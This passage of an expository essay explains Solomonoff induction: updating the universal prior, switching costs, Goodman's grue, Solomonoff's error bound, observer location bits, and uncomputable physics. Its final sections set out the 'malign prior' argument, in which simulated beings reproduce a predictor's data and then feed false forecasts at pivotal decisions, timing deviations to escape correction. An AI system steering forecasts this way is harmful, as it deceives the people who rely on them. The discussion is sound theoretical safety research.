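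With a record of billions of bits, 2^−K(D) looks too small to matter. But the posterior probability of y is the ratio M(Dy) / M(D), and M(D) is tiny too. A better construction avoids most of the loss by using all the programs that print D, and not only the shortest. Let n be the number of bits in the record. Before any surviving program, put a description of n and the instruction to run what follows until it has printed n bits, and then to start afresh on the rest of the input. This takes K(n) + c bits, with a slightly different c, and it works for every surviving program at once. Dividing by M(D) gives

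M(y | D) ≥ 2^(−K(n)−c) · M(y)

The bound depends only on the record's length, so it is the same for a trillion bits from a telescope as for a trillion coin flips. For a typical n around a trillion, K(n) is about 50 bits. After a trillion bits of observation, every computable future therefore still has at least about 10^−15 of the probability it would have if no record came before it, apart from the constant c.

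### The posterior as another universal prior

A universal prior is any prior that gives every computable process positive weight. The posterior gives positive weight to every process that could generate the future data, so up to rescaling it is another universal prior. Each universal machine has its own Solomonoff prior, so one can ask which machine has the posterior as its prior.

Observation in effect replaces the old machine U with a new machine V, which runs its input on U and compares the output with the n-bit record D. If the output begins with D, V removes those n bits and prints the rest. Otherwise V prints nothing. If the input is coin flips, V's output begins with y with probability M(Dy), which is the posterior probability of y before rescaling. V is universal because any program for U gives the same output on V when it follows a prefix that makes U print D and then run the rest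 as a new program.

Updating therefore resembles choosing a machine with the data built in. No surviving program is shorter on V than on U, but the eliminated programs output nothing, and rescaling then has the same effect as shortening every survivor by −log₂ M(D) bits. In the example, B began as a three-bit program with weight 1/8 and ended with 97% of the weight, as if it were only a twentieth of a bit long.

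*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves a related result for a predictor that learns from a collection of separate sequences, as a language model learns from separate documents. The predictor starts with a weighted mixture of the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines. After training, the mixture is again the prior of a single universal machine, so training amounts to replacing one machine with another that suits the data better. Young keeps the sequences separate because joining them into a single stream could add information that was not in the collection, such as an alphabetical order.

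The correspondence also holds in the other direction. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that varying the universal machine gives exactly the same priors as varying the weights in the mixture, provided that the weights are computable. This bears on Altair's proposal. Legg and Hutter knew of no principled way to single out one machine, and someone who accepts any universal machine as a starting point can hardly object that V is illegitimate. The theorem gives no reason to prefer V either, so that reason has to come from the data.

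Calling the posterior a universal prior raises two complications. The first is that its forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1, as M's do, because some surviving programs print nothing after the record, as Hutter notes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. The second comes from the rescaling, which divides M(Dy) by M(D). A computer can approximate both from below, but as these approximations rise, their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no algorithm can approximate the posterior's forecasts from below. Young leaves the weights unscaled for this reason.

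Hutter also mentions another way to use background knowledge D, which is to give it to the universal machine on a separate input tape. An environment ν then has weight 2^−K(ν|D), where K(ν|D) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν given D as input. This favours environments that are easy to describe in terms of D, but it doesn't rule out those that contradict D. For example, the environment that outputs D with every bit flipped has a very short description given D, so it would get a high weight despite being wrong about everything observed so far. To use D as evidence, one has to put it at the start of the sequence, as the update does.

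### What a switch costs

Programs like D* follow the pattern in the data up to some time n and then depart from it. They remain in the posterior as long as n is in the future. Their weight depends on how many extra bits the switch takes, which is about K(n) in Hutter's analysis when the data are simple.

Half of the argument uses a construction like the one above. We can put a description of n, and an instruction to print the wrong bit at time n, in front of any program that has reproduced the data so far. The modified program has 2^(−K(n)−c) of the original's weight. So whatever the data are, the probability of a wrong bit at time n, given the bits before it, is at least about 2^−K(n).

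The other half shows that for simple data it can't be much higher. A first departure from the true sequence at bit 1, at bit 2, at bit 3 and so on are mutually exclusive events, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. If the true sequence is computable, a program can approximate this whole list of probabilities from below. A standard theorem says that any such list falls below a constant times 2^−K(n). The constant depends on how complex the list is, and so on how complex the data are, which gives

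probability of a wrong bit at time n ≤ constant · 2^(2·Km − K(n))

Km is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the true first n bits. It appears twice, once for the complexity of the list and once for dividing by the probability of the past.

For a sequence of ones, Km is a small constant, so the upper and lower bounds both give the probability of a zero after a long run of n ones as 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. For most n this is at most about 1/n. Laplace's older rule, which treats the data as draws from a coin of unknown bias, gives 1/(n + 2). Believing that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, Laplace put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

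The two rules make similar predictions for tomorrow but different ones for the long run. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the sun's rising forever, however often it has risen so far, because the small daily chances of failure add up without limit. Under M, these chances have a finite sum because the program that prints ones forever keeps a fixed positive weight. As the run of sunrises grows, the probability under M that it will never end approaches 1.

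That approach is very slow, because the programs that switch at some later time have a combined weight of about 2^−K(n) summed over all later n. This sum is the same kind of tail as the weight of complex environments. If we estimate it with the same series, the chance that the run ever breaks only halves as the run grows from a million ones to a trillion.

The number of extra bits a program needs to switch at bit n also depends on which number n is, because some large numbers have short descriptions. Describing a typical number near a million takes at least 20 bits, but describing 2^20 takes little more than describing 20. If that description takes 10 bits, M assigns a break at bit 2^20 about a thousand times the probability of a break at a typical time nearby. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, since programmers did expect trouble on 1 January 2000, and cell counts in an early embryo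 follow the powers of two. In practice the effect would largely disappear, because nobody knows how many times the sun has risen, and averaging over the possible starting dates spreads out the spikes in probability.

For a record as complicated as ours, only the lower bound is useful. If the shortest program for the data has 1,000 bits, the upper bound stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until K(n) passes 2,000 bits, which would take a record of nearly 2^2000 bits. The lower bound still implies that adding a switch never takes much more than K(n) bits. But a different next bit might require far fewer extra bits, since a rival program that fits a complex record almost as simply as the true one may predict something else without a built-in switch.

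### Green emeralds and grue ones

Philosophers know programs like D* from Nelson Goodman's 1955 "new riddle of induction." An emerald is *grue* if it has already been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the first implies that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue.

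Whether the prior solves the riddle depends on the machine, because the grue hypothesis needs extra bits for the switch on some machines but may not need them on others. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones on a natural machine, but need not be on a "gruesome" one. Unless there is a reason to prefer the natural machine, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros.

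If a gruesome machine gives D* the weight 1/8 and B the weight 1/256, the same eight bits lead to a 97% probability that the next bit is a 1. Nothing in those bits counts against that forecast. The next bit might, and the usual defence of the prior is that such mistakes can't go on forever.

### The bound on total error

The theorem behind this defence is Solomonoff's, from 1978. Let μ be the true process, which may involve chance but must be computable. At each time, compare the probability that M gives to a 1 with the probability under μ, and square the difference. Then

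expected sum of squared errors over all time ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

The expectation is over sequences drawn from μ, and ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, state the bound as K(μ) · ln 2, because they add up the errors for both symbols. (With M itself in place of the mixture ξ, a constant that depends on the machine has to be added to K(μ).)

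The proof needs only that μ is one of the processes in the mixture, so the mixture's probability for any data is at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability under μ. A forecaster's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecast of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a forecast of one quarter gives a loss of 2. Over any stretch of data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits. Sterkenburg proves more generally that, on every sequence, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any member by at most −log₂ of that member's starting weight. Finally, by Pinsker's inequality, the squared error on each bit is at most half the expected extra loss, measured in nats (bits multiplied by ln 2).

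If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the squared errors sum to at most 347, even over an infinite sequence. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that sum, so there are at most about 34,700 of them on average. If μ is also deterministic, the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, because each such forecast adds at least 1 bit to its total log loss, which can't exceed 1,000 bits.

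### The cost of starting from the prior

The same accounting shows what a predictor loses by starting from the prior instead of the posterior. Suppose B is the truth in the example, and rescale the five prior weights to add to 1. B then starts at 32/121, so the mixture can lose at most 1.92 bits in total. It loses 1.87 of those bits predicting the record. B's posterior weight is then 512/529, so the mixture can lose at most 0.05 bits on all future predictions.

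So a predictor that started from the prior and one that started from the posterior differ by the 1.87 bits that the first lost on the record. Once both have read the record, they make the same forecasts. The difference matters only for a predictor that starts today without having read the record. It can still lose up to K(μ) bits in total on the new data, most of them while learning things it could have learned from the record.

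Chernov and colleagues bound the loss that remains for a predictor that has read a record of length n:

expected future error ≤ (K(μ | D) + K(n)) · ln 2, up to a constant

K(μ | D) is the number of bits needed to describe the true process to someone who already has the record. In their example, the data consist of one random image of 512 by 512 pixels in 24-bit colour, repeated forever. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's bound allows errors on the order of 6.3 million. After the first copy, K(μ | D) is close to zero and so is the bound. A record from our universe can't reveal everything about the future so directly, but any information it gives about the laws behind the data reduces K(μ | D).

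The K(n) term remains even when the record contains everything needed to describe μ. Chernov and colleagues show why with a sequence of n zeros followed by ones forever. Given the n zeros, one can describe this process in a few bits as "switch when the record ends". But M assigns the switch a probability of only about 2^−K(n), so it loses about K(n) bits on that single prediction. The low weight of switching programs limits a predictor's losses in a regular world but causes this loss in a world that does switch.

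*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows that if the true process is drawn at random according to some set of weights, any predictor's expected total squared error equals that of the mixture with those weights, plus the expected total squared distance between the two predictors' forecasts. So if the posterior weights correctly describe what we know, a predictor that ignores the record of observations has a larger expected total squared error than the posterior mixture, by exactly the expected total squared distance between their forecasts.

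Whether a bounded total error is acceptable depends on how many predictions there will be. Suppose the process behind our future data takes a million bits to describe, about as much as a short book. Solomonoff's bound then allows a total squared error of 347,000. That is negligible over a trillion predictions, but a predictor that only has to make the next thousand forecasts could get them all completely wrong without exceeding the bound. The bound also applies only to a predictor that observes without acting, because an agent that acts may never see the data that would correct it.

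## What counts as data from our universe?

The update takes the record D as a single string of bits, with new observations added at the end. Data from our universe don't come in that form. Most people would take "data from our universe" to mean the scientific record, such as star catalogues and medical trials, which millions of people gathered over centuries in no particular order.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) treats the single string as a literal record of what one observer senses. The observer could be a robot whose video camera writes to one ever-growing file. For a person, the string could be the signals in the optic nerve and the other sensory nerves. Science enters the string when the observer comes across it, so a person's string contains every textbook page they have read, along with everything else they have seen and heard.

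Two people who know the same science still have different streams, and sometimes they should make different forecasts. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) gives an example from the cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin. A universe contains equal numbers of large and small civilizations, and the large ones have a thousand times as many people. Each civilization has exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of their own civilization. An astronomer should put the probability of living in a large civilization at 1/2, while an ordinary citizen should put it at about 1000/1001, even if they both know the same science.

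A cosmological theory gives probabilities for the state of the whole universe, but an observer testing it needs probabilities for what she will see, and these depend on where in that universe she might be. Azhar and colleagues conclude that forecasts should use everything the observer believes about herself and her surroundings, including memories that may be false.

An observer's stream also never includes the observer's own death, though the shared record includes many deaths. In a well-known example, AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. A program that fits the data so far and then stops needs extra bits to specify that it stops, and AIXI's own stream has never contained evidence for such a program. *The Problem with AIXI* attributes this failure to the barrier between agent and world, which lets only sensory bits and action bits through, rather than to AIXI's uncomputability.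 Reading about other people's deaths helps only if the reader connects their own stream to one physical body among many.

### Laws, a location and a rule for observations

Suppose a program predicts the camera's file by simulating physics. It needs three parts:

- the laws of physics and the initial conditions, which together produce the history of a universe
- location bits, which pick the camera out of that history
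- a rule that turns the physical states found there into the bits of the file

Hutter writes the laws and initial conditions as a program q that outputs a whole universe. Everything else goes into a program s, which reads that universe and outputs the observations. He selects the pair (q, s) with the smallest length(q) + length(s) among those that reproduce the data so far. The Solomonoff prior keeps all the pairs and gives each a weight of about 2^−(length(q) + length(s)).

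The number of location bits grows with the logarithm of the number of places to choose from. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 particles, and its age is roughly 10^60 of the smallest time units used in physics. Picking one particle at one moment therefore takes

log₂(10^80 · 10^60) = 140 · log₂ 10 ≈ 465 bits.

Hutter gets a smaller figure by numbering stars, planets and people. About 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so the Sun's number takes 75 bits. The Earth's number among eight planets takes 3 bits, and a person's number among 7 billion people takes 33, for a total of 111. But the program then also needs code to recognize a star, a planet and a person in the simulation. This method is shorter than plain coordinates only if that code fits into the 354 bits saved, or 44 bytes, which seems unlikely.

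The length of the observation rule is harder to estimate. For a camera it may be short, because the file is a physical object and the rule only has to specify which memory cells to read, in what order, and which electrical state counts as a 1. A person has no such file, so someone has to decide which events in the nerves count as bits. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists this problem of how to apply the theory to perceptions that aren't strings of symbols.

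If quantum events are random, the laws and the location don't fully determine the data D, and the program gives D a probability P(D) below 1. Hutter therefore adds −log₂ P(D) bits to the total length. This term can be enormous, but it cancels when we compare two theories that give the same probabilities to the same events.

A program's length has to include the bits needed to locate our data in its output. For example, a tiny program can write all the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) as one endless string. This string contains every finite pattern, including a complete coded history of our universe if that history is finite, so the program would be nearly the shortest possible theory of everything if the location didn't count. But finding our history in the string takes about as many bits as writing it down, so the theory predicts nothing until someone supplies all the data.

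Moving to a larger universe is still worthwhile when its simpler laws save more bits than specifying the observer's location adds. Hutter applies this to the Sun-centred model of the planets, which needs extra bits to convert its positions into what an astronomer on a moving Earth sees. It is still better than the Earth-centred model because it saves more bits than that in describing the planets' motions, and it also predicts them more accurately.

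*Summary of UDASSA*, a sketch of how observers fit into the Solomonoff prior, proposes that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs that create a universe and then select an observer in it. It compares these with a program that has the observer's data written into it. An hour of video at 5 million bits a second has 18 billion bits, so if a simulation saves even a small part of them, the saving can easily exceed the bits needed to specify the simulation's laws and the observer's location. But there are many other ways to compress data, and nobody has proved that the shortest program specifies the universe and the location separately. Some of its bits might help specify both.

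### How many bits do the laws of physics take?

Few people have tried to estimate this. Hutter starts from the Standard Model of particle physics, which covers every known force except gravity, and adds gravity. He allows one page for the equations and their 20 or so measured constants, one for the meaning of the symbols, and one for the underlying mathematics. Turning all this into a working simulation, however slow, brings the total to about 10 pages, which is 20,000 bytes or 160,000 bits. Hutter guesses that the shortest program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits.

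*Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) points out that K is uncomputable even for a complete theory of physics, so no general method can check this guess. The length of a working program would give an upper bound on K, but nobody has written one for all of physics, partly because physicists don't yet know how to combine gravity with quantum theory. Hutter's figures also leave little room for complicated initial conditions.

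The constants give a rough minimum for the number of bits needed to specify physics in its present form. With n observations, one can typically measure a constant to within about 1/√n, so ½ log₂ n bits are enough to specify it. For a trillion observations, that is about 20 bits per constant, or 400 bits for 20 constants. A deeper theory might derive the constants from something simpler and save most of these bits. Without one, the figure of 500 bits that circulates in online discussions looks too low, since it leaves only 100 bits for the equations.

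If 16,000 bits is about right, the 465 location bits make the program only 3% longer, but they divide its weight by 2^465, or about 10^140.

### A prior on streams or a prior on universes

An observer who uses the Solomonoff prior is putting a prior on their own stream. An alternative is to weight each whole universe by 2^−length(q) and then condition on the universe containing observers. The two approaches lead to different expectations about how complex our world should look.

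A prior on streams places the observer outside the world, so a program doesn't have to produce the observer. It only has to output a stream of data, and the shortest programs output very simple streams, so an observer should expect a nearly empty world. Under a prior on universes, the world has to be complex enough to produce the observer, but there is no reason to expect it to be much more complex than that.

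Our world seems to fit the second description better. Its laws take at least hundreds of bits to specify, but they don't look much more complex than a world with observers might need. They also give no observer a special position, although a program that outputs a single stream could easily have been built around one observer. People who study the world find that brains inside it seem to produce their thoughts, which would be a strange coincidence if the observer were outside it.

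This comparison is uneven, though, because it assumes an observer exists when conditioning the prior on universes but doesn't condition the prior on streams in the same way. Conditioning the prior on streams on ten minutes of human experience would also eliminate the empty worlds, and programs that simulate physics might then have most of the remaining weight. *Law without law* goes further and starts from the observer alone, with the single postulate that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. From this it recovers many features of ordinary physics, including the appearance of an external world with simple, computable laws. Nobody knows how complex a world needs to be to contain observers, so the claim that ours is only slightly more complex than necessary is also a guess.

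Conditioning only on the existence of observers is also too weak. The endless string formed by writing out all the binary numbers contains coded histories of every finite universe, observers included, and its program is far shorter than the Standard Model. If a universe only had to contain an observer somewhere, this string would keep a huge share of the weight and predict nothing. A prior on universes therefore also needs a rule for weighting the places where an observer might be.

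Azhar and colleagues propose treating the real observer as a random pick from all observers, at all moments, whose beliefs match the real observer's current beliefs. Each universe that a theory allows is then weighted in proportion to its number of matches. Suppose a theory gives equal probability to a small universe with one match and a large universe with a thousand. After this weighting, the large universe is a thousand times as probable as the small one.

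Counting location bits can give a different answer. If the large universe also has a thousand times as many places, each address in it takes about 10 more bits, which cancels the advantage of its thousand matches. Both methods give odds of about 1,000 to 1 if the two universes have the same number of places.

In an infinite universe the number of matches may be infinite, and counting them gives no answer without a rule for comparing infinities. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and Azhar and colleagues set it aside. Using location bits avoids this problem because the weights of all the addresses in a universe add up to at most 1. However, some addresses have unusually short descriptions, just as some large numbers do. An observer at such an address gets more weight than an exact copy elsewhere, although the two have identical experiences. It is hard to justify the claim that one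 is more likely to be the observer with the shorter address.

### Three ways to enter background knowledge

An evaluator who already knows some science can put it at the start of the data, give it to the programs as an extra input, or build it into the universal machine. Putting a record first is equivalent to using a machine with the record built in, as the construction of V showed. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) relates the machine to the extra input. If U₁ is a machine with a lot of built-in knowledge and U is a plain one, the knowledge can move to a memory bank B that U reads:

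P_U₁(x) = P_U(x | B)

Using a plain machine and a memory bank has the advantage that everyone can see what the evaluator assumed.

Whether knowledge is put before the data or given as an extra input matters for something like a physics textbook. Suppose the new data are a camera's file. If the book's text comes first, a surviving program has to print the whole book and then the file. This is reasonable if the camera has just filmed the book. But if the evaluator simply joined the two, a program that simulates our universe has to read the book in one place and then switch to the camera in another, so it has to specify both locations. If the book is an extra input, a program can use it without reproducing it.

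*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* adds that extra knowledge y on the input tape never misguides, because K(μ | y) ≤ K(μ), up to a constant. A program can ignore the tape, so the bound on total error gets no worse, but individual forecasts still can. If the tape holds a table of wrong planetary positions, a program that copies the table is very short and will dominate the forecasts until observations refute it. Text at the start of the data carries a different risk, because a predictor has to explain why the text exists, and one possible explanation is that its authors made mistakes.

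Hutter recommends starting with a long string that contains all our scientific knowledge and predicting how it continues, which makes the forecasts less sensitive to the choice among reasonable universal machines. This works well for someone forecasting their own observations. But an agent will receive a different stream from its evaluator's, and updating directly on the evaluator's stream only forecasts what the evaluator will see next. A robot in a warehouse, for example, is subject to the same laws but has its own location and sensors. The evaluator therefore has to keep what the record shows about q and replace s, which is possible only if the two can be told apart.

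### If physics is not computable

All of this assumes that a program can generate the data, or at least their probabilities. Legg and Hutter knew of no evidence against this. They added that quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones but can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time. They expected the discovery of an uncomputable process to lead to a stronger model of computation, on which one could rebuild the intelligence measure. Even then, computable approximations would stay very accurate across a huge range of situations.

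Wei Dai, whose ideas *Summary of UDASSA* builds on, objected that someone using a prior over programs could never recognize a "halting oracle", a black box that correctly tells whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this. After enough correct answers, a person would conclude that the box is a halting oracle, but the Solomonoff prior gives that hypothesis a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise.

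This matters surprisingly little for forecasting. Suppose we ask the box whether each of the first million programs on a list stops. If we knew how many of them stop, we could work out every answer by running them all in parallel until that many had stopped, since the rest never will. That number takes about 20 bits to write down, so a fairly short program can print all million answers. A Solomonoff predictor therefore loses at most a few dozen bits over all million answers, plus a constant that depends on the machine. None of the programs it considers gives the box's answers to every possible question, but for any finite set of answers, at least one of them fits.

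A human forecaster who uses computable methods can't do much better than the mixture, because the mixture includes those methods and Sterkenburg's bound on its extra loss holds on every sequence.

Bets are a harder case, and Wei Dai built an example from busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before it stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. In the example, players bet on one bit per round, and a correct bet on 0 pays 2^100 times as much as a correct bet on 1. The bit is 0 in rounds BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, and 1 in every other round.

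After a few of these zeros, the predictor gives a probability above 2^−100 to a zero in any round that has a short enough description in terms of the earlier ones. So it bets on 0 in rounds such as 2 · BB(8) and loses. Once the numbers are large enough, describing the next busy beaver number takes more than 100 bits, so the predictor bets on 1 in that round and misses the prize. A person who recognized the pattern would at least avoid the losing bets on 0.

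But it isn't clear how anyone could recognize numbers that nobody can compute, unless someone told them the rule. Adding hypotheses that use a halting oracle would cover this game, but programs with an oracle have a halting problem of their own, which that oracle can't solve. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends the smallest class of hypotheses that contains the true one, because every unnecessary hypothesis takes weight away from the others. There is no sign of uncomputable physics so far, so that advice favours keeping to computable hypotheses.

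## Which misleading programs survive the update?

A program survives the update if it reproduces the record, even if it describes a world quite unlike ours. Some survivors switch to a new pattern later, but the extra bits needed to specify the switch keep their weight low. A program could also simulate another universe whose inhabitants have worked out what our data look like and deliberately copy them. They could keep copying until a moment that matters to them and then write something false. The program would need no extra bits for the switch, because the inhabitants would decide on it themselves.

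Paul Christiano raised this possibility in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu explained it in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Here, "malign" means that the prior's forecasts may serve the aims of simulated beings at the expense of whoever relies on the forecasts. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025, which still differ on several of the premises.

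### How simulated beings could influence a forecast

The argument assumes that some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for an instruction specifying which cell to read as output, and when. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range that Xu puts at 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are the least certain part of this estimate. A pattern of ten cells can grow forever, but nobody has found one that produces anything like an intelligent creature. Such a pattern might take an enormous time to do so, but the prior ignores running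 time.

The next premise is that these beings could learn their own physics, notice how simple it is, and conclude that programs running their universe have substantial weight in the prior. If the output of such a program depends on something they can control, they control a small part of the prior's forecasts. They do this without changing the prior, which is a fixed mathematical object. Their decisions are steps in the program's calculation, so its output depends on them.

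The simulated beings also need a motive to mislead. They would have one if they cared about what happens in other universes and someone in one of those universes was about to make an important decision with the help of the prior, because a false forecast could change that decision. In one of Xu's examples, people ask which program they should write and run next, and the forecast leads them to build something that serves the simulated beings.

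Their program's forecast counts only if the program has matched everything the predictor has observed. So they look for important decisions that depend on the prior, reproduce the data the predictor has seen, and deviate only when such a decision comes up.

### When would their program outweigh the honest one?

The last premise is that a program of this kind has at least as much weight as the honest program, which simulates our physics and reads off the data. The honest program needs location bits to find the predictor's data in our universe, and a rule for turning physical states into data. The simulated beings (the simulators, from here on) can save most of these bits. They save location bits by choosing only among predictors whose decisions matter, which excludes places like the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, and they save on the rule by writing the data out directly as bits.

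The agents inside a misleading program must choose our universe from those they could imitate. Suppose they choose each universe with probability proportional to its weight. Their random events come from the program's random input, so a choice with probability 2^−16,000 adds 16,000 bits to the program, as many as the honest program needs to specify our laws.

An illustrative count could look like this:

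| Bits needed for | Honest program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators' universe and its output | 0 | 128 |
| The simulators' decision to go ahead | 0 | 10 |
| Our laws and initial conditions | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Finding the predictor | 465 | 100 |
| Turning physical states into data | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 16,665 | 16,238 |

The 128 bits are Xu's guess, and the 16,000 and 465 are the earlier estimates for physics and location. The 10 bits come from assuming that one such civilization in a thousand goes ahead. The 100 and the 200 are invented for the example. With these numbers, the simulators' program is 427 bits shorter than the honest one, so it has more than 10^128 times the weight.

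The result depends heavily on the first row. The simulators' program needs 565 fewer bits than the honest program for finding the predictor and reading its data, and 10 more for deciding to act. It is therefore shorter only if the simulators' universe and its output can be specified in fewer than 555 bits, or about 69 bytes. Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes includes values well below and well above that. At 1,000 bytes, the honest program is shorter by 7,445 bits.

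Xu reaches a more confident conclusion by comparing the 10 to 1,000 bytes with the complexity of the data that the predictor has observed, which would be at least a megabyte. That leaves the simulators nearly a million bytes to spare. But the honest program has to reproduce the same data, so most of the megabyte adds equally to the length of both programs. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth makes a more relevant comparison, between the bits needed to specify the physics of the simulators' universe and the bits needed to point to one particular predictor in ours. Wyeth isn't sure which is larger.

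A version by Wei Dai, which Wyeth quotes, does not need a tiny universe. In it, the simulators have the same physics as we do and differ only in their initial conditions. The programs for their universe and ours then both contain the same laws, followed by initial conditions and an address, and neither is obviously longer. If the simulators have filled their universe with a trillion copies of ours, many more addresses in it lead to our data. This version assumes instead that civilizations like ours fairly often go on to run such simulations and want to interfere in them.

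### What a deviation costs

Until the simulators deviate, both programs print the same bits, so the update multiplies both weights by the same number. The 427-bit difference therefore stays the same during that time, however many observations are added.

A wrong bit then eliminates every program that printed it. If all the simulators' programs deviate at once, the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of about 2^−427, and the honest program then has nearly all the weight. The simulators would do better to have different programs deviate at different times. Each time programs with more than half of the total weight print a wrong bit, the honest program's share at least doubles. Its share starts at 2^−427, so this can happen at most 427 times.

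For someone forecasting the weather every hour, 427 bad forecasts are a minor nuisance. The danger is greater when one forecast matters far more than the rest. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a predictor that has to forecast what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so that people can get the answer without waiting. If they act on the forecast immediately, the simulators can supply a false answer, and the observation that would refute their program won't come until a year later.

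The simulators' program contains no instruction to switch at a given time, so the usual penalty for a switch doesn't apply in full. Wyeth points out that timing still matters when the simulators might interfere at many different moments. If they are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 moments, programs that deviate at a given moment have only a thousandth of the simulators' weight, which reduces their lead at that moment from 427 bits to 417. Every moment that passes normally also eliminates the programs that would have deviated then.

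Wyeth expects the predictor to learn eventually that nobody is interfering, though this could take a great many years. Pivotal moments have short descriptions, and there are few short descriptions, so these moments become rarer as the record grows. Wei Dai adds that the simulators could abandon each simulation after interfering in it and start another from an untouched copy, which would maintain a supply of simulations that haven't deviated yet.

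### Can the simulators find the output?

Beings inside a program can't see what it prints. This is Michael Cohen's main objection in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), and Christiano replied at length in the comments.

In Cohen's example, the program is a Turing machine with separate instructions for running the universe and for writing output. There are 80 output instructions, and each can be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". Because the two sets of instructions are independent, the inhabitants might learn everything about the first and nothing about the second. They would then face 3^80 equally likely possibilities. Betting on one of them succeeds with probability 3^−80, which is equivalent to adding 127 bits to the program.

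Christiano answered that almost none of these simple output rules would print what a camera sees, either. A machine needs a lot of extra instructions to read the magnetized spots on one hard drive on a moving planet. The inhabitants can instead write in places that a simple rule is more likely to pick out, such as the most energetic events in their universe or the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. They can also use many such places at once, so they don't have to rely on one guess.

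In the table above, replacing the 16 bits that Xu allowed for reading a cell with 127 bits for guessing the output would not put the honest program ahead. But the output might take more than 127 bits to specify. Life takes a long time to evolve, so the misleading program has to start reading late in the universe's history, and Wyeth notes that a pointer to a late time may be long. Xu replies that some very large numbers have short descriptions, and the simulators could wait for a time that has one. If their output took 465 bits to locate, as our camera does, the honest program would be 22 bits shorter and have about 4 million times the weight.

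So Christiano has a good answer to the claim that the simulators' output is uniquely hard to locate. He has a weaker answer to why anyone would make the effort, since they would never find out whether it had worked. He suggests that a civilization could decide to try with a probability of 1%, which adds only 7 bits. Cohen objects that sensible agents don't choose their priorities at random, and that Christiano keeps adding a few more bits to make them behave in ways that don't serve their goals.

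If many simulating civilizations try to push the same forecast in different directions, their efforts might cancel out. Xu thinks one simple universe could have most of the influence over any given decision. If none does, a hundred equally influential civilizations could each act with a probability of 1%, so that each can expect a hundredth of the gains without competing. They would have to coordinate without communicating, which Wyeth counts among the obstacles.

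### Can they simulate someone who uses the prior?

No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so no one in a computable universe uses it exactly. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this creates a dilemma for the simulators, who live in a computable universe themselves. If their target uses the exact prior, they can't simulate the target and don't know which forecasts would be useful to them. If the target uses a computable approximation, they can study the target, but their influence on the exact prior may no longer matter. A practical approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to simulate the evolution of a civilization before it prints anything useful is extremely slow.

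Timing is also a problem. A predictor whose approximation includes the simulators' program must run that program, in which the simulators simulate the predictor, which runs the program, and so on. Every level is slower than the one above it, because it shares its computer with galaxies and other things irrelevant to the forecast. By the time the simulation reaches the output that the simulators want to change, they have already produced that output themselves.

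Several people replied that the simulators could predict the target by reasoning, without simulating every detail. A chess program can't endlessly simulate an opponent who is simulating it, but it can play well while treating moves far ahead as random. nostalgebraist answered that this works only if the errors stay small. If each approximation contains another, the errors might grow at each level until the result isn't even roughly right.

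The reflective oracle is the nearest thing to a formal treatment in that discussion. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. When every definite answer would make itself false, the device answers at random to avoid a contradiction. One commenter argued that simulators who used such a device to plan a message would send random noise. Another gave a counterexample in which only 2 of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with the device's predictions about them, so its answer narrows the choice by 99 bits. It is still unclear which case resembles the simulators' problem, and nobody in the discussion had a mathematical model that could settle this.

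### Limits on computing time

The simulators' program does well partly because the Solomonoff prior doesn't count running time. The speed prior does, by adding the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, but this has only a small effect on the illustrative count. If simulating our universe takes 10^140 steps, the running time adds 465 bits to the honest program's length. The simulators' program has to do the same work inside a larger universe. If that work makes up one part in 10^20 of everything that happens there, the simulators' program gets 465 + 66 bits longer, and it is still shorter than the honest program by 361 bits.

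A strict time limit has a much larger effect. No computer in our universe could run either program to the end, so any limit a real predictor could meet gives both a weight of zero. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one reader proposed using only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed number of steps. Such a predictor is computable, and the usual bound on total loss still holds, but only relative to programs within those limits.

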